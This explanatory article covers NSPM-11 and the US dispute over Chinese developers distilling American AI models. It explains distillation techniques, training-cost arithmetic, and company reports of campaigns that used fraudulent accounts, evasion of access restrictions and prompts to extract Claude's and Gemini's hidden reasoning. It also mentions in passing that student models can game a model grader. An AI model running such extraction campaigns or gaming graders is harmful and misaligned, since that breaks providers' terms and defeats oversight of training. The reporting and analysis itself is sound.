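# NSPM-11 and US measures against Chinese distillation of American AI models

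## The memorandum and the dispute behind it

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders US military and intelligence agencies to adopt artificial intelligence faster. Most of it concerns buying and testing AI systems, training staff to use them and finding enough computing power. One paragraph, section 4(c), covers protecting American companies' most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. The word occurs only once in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The dispute behind it was well under way by early 2025. American companies, and later the US government, accuse Chinese developers of collecting the output of American models in bulk to build rival ones.

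The public text of NSPM-11 never names China. Trump wrote only of "adversaries and strategic competitors", and the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to "global threats". Reporters made the connection to China. GovExec (2026) set the distillation clause beside an accusation that the White House had made against China in April, and The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* called the alleged Chinese querying of American models "the explicit concern". That is a fair guess at the motive, but the public text does not state it. Official documents from before and after the memorandum do mention China. Six weeks before the signing, a White House office accused entities "principally based in China", as quoted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026).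 Three months after the signing, the NSA (National Security Agency) and two other agencies issued a public warning with "China-Based" in its title. Trump also called for a classified annex to NSPM-11 within 90 days. Its contents, which may be more direct, are not public.

### An order to agencies

A national security presidential memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Unlike a statute, it does not require a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it without one. In section 3(f) of NSPM-11, Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

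Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, including the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The secretary of commerce is not among them, although the Commerce Department runs the export controls on AI chips and keeps the Entity List, the list of foreign parties to whom US exports need a license. NSPM-11 contains no penalties for Chinese companies. Section 7 requires the agencies to carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress provides, and says that it creates no rights enforceable in court. By itself, the memorandum therefore binds no private company. An AI developer could legally turn down the government's help under section 4(c), which refers only to "willing" companies. Biden's memorandum was similar. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it in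 the entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* as applying primarily to the government.

The order can still affect companies as suppliers. Trump directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and to ensure that no vendor can disable or materially alter a system in military use without the government's approval. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz connect these clauses to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the firm a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is also one of the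 main complainants about Chinese distillation, so the administration was offering to protect the technology of a company with which it was in open conflict over other matters.

The general policy has four "pillars". Adoption means getting frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to national security staff without delay. Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source systems to government missions. Assurance requires agencies to check that the systems are reliable and remain controllable. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and prohibits censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

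The memorandum departs from Biden's policy more in some areas than in others. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, particularly in the insistence that humans in the chain of command stay responsible. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a bigger shift in testing. Biden's administration had frontier models tested voluntarily through a civilian standards body, while Trump brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. Nguyen mentions distillation as one item in a list of things on which government and companies might cooperate, and it has about the same weight in the memorandum.

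### Distillation and theft

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models but keep the models on servers they control. A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, determine its output. The Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Customers of the American companies never receive the parameters. Their software sends a request through an API (application programming interface), the paid channel to the model, and gets an answer back. A request and its answer together are called an exchange. The companies charge for text by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word.

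DeepSeek and several of the other Chinese developers in this dispute release open-weight models, which means they publish the parameters and anyone can download and run the models. Everyone who downloads such a model also gets whatever capabilities it gained by distilling an American model.

Distillation requires only exchanges with a strong model, the teacher. A developer sends it questions, keeps the answers, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found a small, openly published example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these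 to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive query once and can train on the answer as often as it likes.

Distillation is not illegal, and developers all over the world use it, often to make cheaper models from their own larger ones. Even the September warning from the NSA and its partners calls distillation "legitimate and useful" in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The American companies object to distillation without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its agreement.

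The neutral name for distillation in breach of such terms is "unauthorized distillation". Officials prefer "adversarial" or "malicious" distillation, companies speak of "distillation attacks", and the drafters of a House bill chose "model extraction attacks". Much of the dispute is about this wording. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use, and that calling it an attack is a double standard, as quoted in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right about the technique, but its reply leaves open whether particular companies broke the terms under which they had access, or hid their identities to get it.

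American officials also speak of stealing, which blurs the distinction between stealing a model and distilling it. That distinction affects both the harm and the remedy. Someone who steals a model's parameters, by breaking into a server or bribing an employee, can run the model at full strength on suitable hardware, with no further training or contact with the owner. A developer that distills a model gets text rather than parameters, and must still train its own model on that text. The original model's owner has processed every request and usually charged for it. *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'* (Ticong, 2026) makes the distinction in a subheading, "Not one hack, but a grind". Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

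Insider theft does occur in the AI industry. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Locked data centers and background checks on staff help against such theft, but they do little against a customer who distills a model by asking it many well-chosen questions. A company can find that customer only by studying the traffic across its accounts. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 covers both problems in one paragraph, and several of its measures, such as help with vetting personnel, are better suited to insider theft than to distillation.

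### The parties

The dispute centers on three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), and Google (which makes Gemini). The September advisory also lists Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, among the models that Chinese developers targeted.

The advisory accuses six Chinese companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud computing company that also makes the Qwen models, while the other five are younger and focus on AI. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series. OpenAI and Anthropic had already named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax early in 2026.

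The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made the US government's first formal accusation. Its director, Michael Kratsios, advises the president on science and technology and has been the administration's most visible voice on the subject. The operational work falls largely to the NSA, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and defends sensitive government networks. Trump assigned the section 4(c) partnerships to the NSA's director, acting through the agency's AI Security Center, together with the secretaries of war and energy and the director of national intelligence. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks, joined the NSA in the September advisory.

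Washington's concern grew out of its chip policy. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and The Next Web interprets the turn toward protecting models as an acknowledgement that these restrictions are not fully effective. A developer that is short of chips can reduce the computing it needs by learning from a model that somebody else has paid to train. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

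### From DeepSeek R1 to December 2026

Suspicion preceded the first public quarrel. In 2024, as Just Security recounts, security researchers at Microsoft saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. The main events since then are these:

- January 2025: DeepSeek released its R1 model, and David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.
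- February 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic published accusations of large-scale distillation by Chinese developers.
- April 22, 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.
- April 23, 2026: OSTP released a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which Kratsios accused mainly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns.
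- June 5, 2026: Trump signed NSPM-11.
- June 17, 2026: The administration was holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, to avoid friction with Beijing, as reported by Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.
- July 2026: Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, an episode that Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, covered.
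- September 8, 2026: The NSA, FBI and CISA issued their joint advisory against the six companies, and China's commerce ministry rejected it the next day.
- November 19, 2026: A Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centers took effect.
- December 2026: The dispute remained unsettled, with the House bill not yet law at last report and Chinese developers under growing pressure from company safeguards and chip rules.

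Diplomacy had resolved little by then. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on the day the chip rule took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported warm words but continuing disagreement over AI chips and export controls. In October, a bipartisan group in Congress had proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance against distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The House sanctions bill was still pending in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

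The clearest sign of a practical effect came from the companies' own defenses. The Business Times reported on November 26 that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. That explanation came from one anonymous person. The article also said Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing access. That delay would result from losing access to chips, not from safeguards against distillation.

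## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

Distillation comes late in a model's development. By then the student model has learned language and general knowledge from an enormous amount of text, and its developer wants to add particular skills, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the student further to reproduce example answers, and most of the work is in assembling those examples.

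### From prompts to a trained student

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, examined that work in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. For each one, they changed one step of the procedure, built a set of 31,600 examples, trained the same small Qwen model on it and compared the test scores.

A developer first chooses the prompts. They can come from online forums, programming contests or textbooks, or another model can write them. Guha and colleagues tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, and found that using the best one or two worked better than mixing many. They then filtered the questions, and found that keeping those a language model rated as hard, or answered at length, produced better student models than the filters developers normally apply to web text.

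The developer next sends the questions to the teacher and stores the answers. Because a language model picks each token partly at random, it can answer the same question differently each time. Guha and colleagues could enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold by asking each question repeatedly, and student models trained on the added answers improved markedly.

Developers then filter the outputs. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run generated code against tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. They also removed chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer) that mixed languages or were hard to read. For some questions that no simple rule could settle, they had a second model compare the answer with a reference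 solution. The answers came from an earlier version of DeepSeek's own model, but the same filters work on any model's answers. It is less clear how much filtering helps, since Guha and colleagues tried numerous ways of removing bad answers and found no significant improvement from any of them.

Finally, the developer trains the student, tests it on questions kept out of the training data, and collects more examples in the areas where the student is weak. The OpenThoughts project went through four such rounds, revising its method each time. Its 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 14% to 69%.

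### Learning from probabilities

The original form of distillation uses the teacher model's probabilities as well as its text. At each position in an answer, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks one token, which is all a reader sees. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), argued that the probabilities of the rejected options are worth learning too. In their example, an image classifier shown a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two shows how the classifier generalizes.

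A setting called the temperature, *T*, makes such small probabilities easier to learn from. If *z*ᵢ is the teacher's score for option *i*, the probability of that option is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores three possible next words at 4, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | Word scored 4 | Word scored 2 | Word scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

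The words rank in the same order in both rows, but at temperature 2 the two lower-ranked words have enough probability to influence training, so the student can learn that the second word was a reasonable alternative and the third a poor one.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\,p^{(1)}) \;+\; \alpha\,T^2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q^{(T)}\,\|\,p^{(T)}\right)$$

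Here *p* stands for the student's probabilities, *q* for the teacher's, and the superscript for the temperature. The cross-entropy, CE, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct answer *y*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, equals Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The developer sets the balance between the two terms with *α*. Raising the temperature shrinks the teacher's influence on each training step by a factor of about *T*², and multiplying by *T*² restores it. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy as well. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the two versions differ only by a quantity that does not depend on the student, so they have the same effect in training.

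In the same example, suppose one student scores the three words exactly as the teacher does and another scores them 4, 0 and 2. If the first word is correct, both students give it a probability of 0.87 and have the same cross-entropy, about 0.14, so correct labels alone cannot distinguish them. At temperature 2, the divergence from the teacher is zero for the matching student and about 0.15 for the other, or 0.62 when multiplied by *T*².

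Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

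### Learning from text alone

A customer who buys access to a closed model can seldom use that formula, because it requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens at each position. The company's API reference, *Create chat completion*, now warns that support for such options varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Google may have stopped returning probabilities for some newer models, though the evidence is one user's complaint on its developer forum, not a statement of company policy. The post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, says that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no probabilities, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

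Another obstacle is that models from different companies often divide text into different tokens. The formula compares the teacher's and student's probabilities token by token, so both models must divide text the same way.

Text avoids both problems. The student's developer treats the teacher's written answers as if they were correct and adjusts the student's parameters, *θ*, to make those answers as probable as possible:

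$$\max_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log p_{\theta}\!\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

In this formula, *x*ᵢ is a prompt, *y*ᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, and *t* is the position of a token in that answer. A token adds 0.69 to the error if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the student gives it 0.01. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different from the teacher.

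The method goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), a paper on machine translation. Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences. Instead, they trained the student on one translation of each source sentence, to which the teacher gave a high probability. In German-to-English translation, that one translation carried on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Students trained this way did better than students trained on word-by-word probabilities when translating English to German, and about equally well with Thai and English. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, calls the text-based method "hard" distillation and the probability-based one "soft".

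A customer can also recover some of the probabilities the API withholds by repeating a question. In the example above, a customer who asked for the next word 1,000 times would see the first word about 867 times, the second about 117 times and the third about 16 times. Nobody could map every possible continuation of a long answer this way. But according to *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, training on sampled answers pushes the student, on average, toward the same goal as training on the probabilities. An API that returns only text makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it.

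### Answers, reasoning, actions and grades

What the student learns depends on what its developer collects. Plain answers, the simplest material, teach it the form of a good response and whatever facts and methods the text contains. But the student may resemble its teacher only superficially. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. Some answers also reach a student without its developer querying the teacher, because people post them online. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, but say they did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final stage of that training.

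Chains of thought show the student model how to reach an answer. The solution to a competition problem may be a single number, while the reasoning before it contains the choice of method, the false starts and the checks, all of which the student can imitate. American companies hide or alter much of this reasoning as a defense, which gives distillers a reason to look for substitutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts, attributed to DeepSeek, that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A plausible explanation written afterward may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it can still serve as training text.

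A growing share of the interest is in agents, models that use tools to work through a task in steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a compact definition of the record that a developer collects:

$$\tau = \left(s,\; u,\; (a_0,o_0),\; (a_1,o_1),\; \ldots,\; (a_T,o_T)\right)$$

The record begins with standing instructions *s* and a task *u*. Each action *a*, such as a command to open a file, is followed by an observation *o*, such as the file's contents. Here *T* is the number of the last step, not a temperature. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must adapt a program to a new version of a software library. The agent runs the tests, finds that the library has dropped a function, and replaces that function everywhere. A wider test reveals that the change broke something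 else, so the agent undoes it, writes a small adapter and tests again. The finished code would show only the adapter, but the full record also shows how to notice a mistake and recover from it.

During training, the developer normally counts errors only on the tokens that the teacher wrote. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026) describes this standard setup, in which the student sees the tools' output but does not have to predict it. The student learns which tool to call and what input to give it. Even a small dataset can strongly affect the student. In an experiment reported in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 200 records from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced nearly all of Claude's patterns in how one tool call depends on another, though other measures of similarity rose much less.

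The strongest agent is not always the best one to copy. For *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), Yang, Tao and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei collected 8,100 records of successful attempts at the same tasks from each of four teacher models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%. But a 32-billion-parameter student scored 15.5% when trained on Claude's records and 20.6% when trained on DeepSeek's.

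Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two teacher models work. Claude finished in 3.8 turns on average, while DeepSeek's model took 7.3, often inspecting files before changing them and checking the result afterward. When the researchers excluded those inspection steps from the training signal, the DeepSeek-taught student's score fell to 13.8%. A student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts scored 16.1%, slightly better than the student trained on Claude's successes. Both students in the study were small by the standards of the companies in this dispute, and a larger one might learn more from Claude's shorter solutions. Even so, the result suggests that access to the best American model doesn't automatically yield the best training data. Guha and colleagues found something similar in mathematics and science, where Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the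 higher-scoring DeepSeek-R1.

A teacher can also serve as a grader. In reinforcement learning the student writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to supply such scores by judging answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. DeepSeek's published training method shows how scores become training. For each question the student writes a group of answers with scores *r*ᵢ, and each answer receives a relative value

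$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If a grader gives four answers 9, 6, 6 and 3 points, their values are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable, and the two average answers have no effect.

When a teacher model grades a student model's attempts, the student learns which attempts the teacher judges better, without copying the teacher's sentences. This is most useful for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result. Guo and colleagues say that reliable scoring is hard to build for such tasks, and that a student may discover tricks that earn points from a model grader without doing the work well. A more discerning grader is harder to fool. Reinforcement learning also needs many exercises, and Anthropic says some developers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of them. The teacher can write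 these exercises without solving them.

### On-policy distillation

A student model trained on stored answers learns only from situations that the teacher got into. If, early in an answer, the student makes a mistake that the teacher would never have made, it has no example of how to continue, and the errors can accumulate. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which the total error grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error.

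On-policy distillation addresses this by reversing the roles. The student writes the answer, and the teacher evaluates each token of it. Thinking Machines uses this measure of error for the student's next token, *x*ₜ₊₁:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\right]$$

The symbol *π* stands for a model's probabilities. If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If both gave it 0.5, the penalty is zero.

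In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a student model was asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the melting. The words that began the wrong line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier words. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single low score, without showing where it went wrong.

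The extra detail reduces the computing needed for training. Thinking Machines quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started with a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU (AI chip) hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800 hours.

An outsider can hardly use this method on a closed model, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. The option in OpenAI's 2023 guide returned probabilities for the OpenAI model's own output. Song and Zheng describe partial substitutes that need only text. For example, the teacher can continue an answer that the student began, or a developer can compare the two models' answers and turn the differences into grading criteria. These methods respond to the student's own mistakes but lack the token-by-token corrections, which gives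 developers who own the teacher or can download it an advantage over those who depend on someone else's API.

### What the answers cost

Collecting answers is fairly cheap. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese developers combined. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens and output cost $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers would total 32 billion tokens and cost $480,000. The average length and the price are illustrative assumptions, not figures from Anthropic.

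Longer answers would raise the total. The roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1 averaged 5,355 tokens, and at that length the same 16 million exchanges would cost about $1.3 million. Agent work would add to this because the customer also pays for input, and each request may include a long history of earlier steps. If every request contained 10,000 tokens of input at an assumed $3 per million, the input would add $480,000. The estimate excludes resellers' fees or discounts, answers the developer throws away, and the cost of training the student model.

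Producing the answers can take more computing than training on them. In Thinking Machines' example, generating 400,000 answers with a 32-billion-parameter teacher required about 8.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and training an 8-billion-parameter student on them required about 3.8 × 10²⁰. When a distiller uses an API, the teacher's owner does the larger computation and the distiller pays for it by the token. A cost of this size does little to deter a well-funded developer, for whom getting access is the harder problem.

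### Authorized uses

Researchers invented most of these techniques for developers working with their own models. Hinton and colleagues combined ten speech-recognition networks into one that kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from using all ten. Kim and Rush's best student model translated ten times faster than its teacher, with little loss of quality. DeepSeek used output from its own R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

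By 2026 developers were also using distillation to merge models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then combining them into a single student through on-policy distillation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similarly merging two experts, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. In both cases the developer owned every teacher and could read all of its output probabilities.

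Open-weight models make these methods available to outsiders. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT license and expressly allowed others to distill it. Guha and colleagues used R1 for most of their experiments and QwQ-32B for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also compute its output probabilities, and so can use the 2015 formula and on-policy distillation if the two models' vocabularies match.

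Some companies sell distillation as a service. Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines, lets customers train a student and query a teacher's probabilities without running the hardware themselves. Its published recipes, as updated in June 2026, use two versions of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model from Alibaba, as teacher and student.

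## What US companies reported and how it reached the White House

Before 2026, the public learned of the companies' suspicions mostly secondhand. Microsoft's security researchers noticed the heavy traffic on OpenAI's API in 2024, and David Sacks accused DeepSeek in January 2025, but neither published the records behind their suspicions. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic put their complaints in writing within eleven days of each other.

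### The February disclosures

In its February 12 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the output of American models automatically. A Reuters report in The News quoted both passages. OpenAI also described "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defenses and accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. It published the memo the same day, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

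The passages that Reuters quoted do not give the number of accounts or answers or explain how OpenAI connected the accounts with DeepSeek's staff, so readers cannot check the connection from them. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses but barred customers from using its output "to create imitation frontier AI models", as quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. It also warned that models made this way can lack the safeguards of the originals.

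Anthropic gave much more detail on February 23, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributed just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the company that OpenAI had singled out.

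The three developers wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax focused on agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot's requests covered coding, data analysis, image interpretation and agents that operate a computer, and the company later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek sought reasoning and grading, and also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

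Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions. It relied on network addresses, the infrastructure behind the accounts, and request metadata, which is the information sent with a request other than its text. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans, and it detected the campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

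Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it mostly published its conclusions: the totals, the targets, a description of its methods and one prompt that approximated those it had seen. It left out the account records, the network addresses, the researchers' names and the dates of the campaigns. Instead, it sent technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". Some of this secrecy is justified, because a distiller who knows which signals gave an account away can avoid them next time. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

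Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts instructed Gemini to write its internal reasoning in the user's language. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that whoever sent them wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems detected the attempt in real time and protected the full reasoning.

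But Google did not accuse any Chinese company. In its threat report, it attributed the extraction attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, and it repeated this in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026). Google did name several hacking groups based in China elsewhere in the threat report, saying they had used Gemini for reconnaissance and programming. It either could not tell who was behind the extraction attempts or chose not to identify them.

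Later accounts often left out this difference. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies in February. Yusuf Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House select committee in written testimony for an April 16 hearing that all major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. He cited Google's threat report. Mahmood also stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and cited DeepSeek's own paper on its use of external data. In that paper, DeepSeek admits only that its web data contained OpenAI-generated answers.

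### Larger numbers from June to September

The next accusation involved Alibaba, a much larger company. In a June 10 letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day.

In September the company added Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.AI), the electronics maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime to the three Chinese developers it had accused in February, bringing the total to seven. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of the seven. The counts cover different periods, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes, so the daily averages in the last column allow a better comparison than the totals.

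| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
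| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times February's total. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so the two can't be added together. The growth may reflect better detection as well as more distillation, because a company counts only the campaigns it finds.

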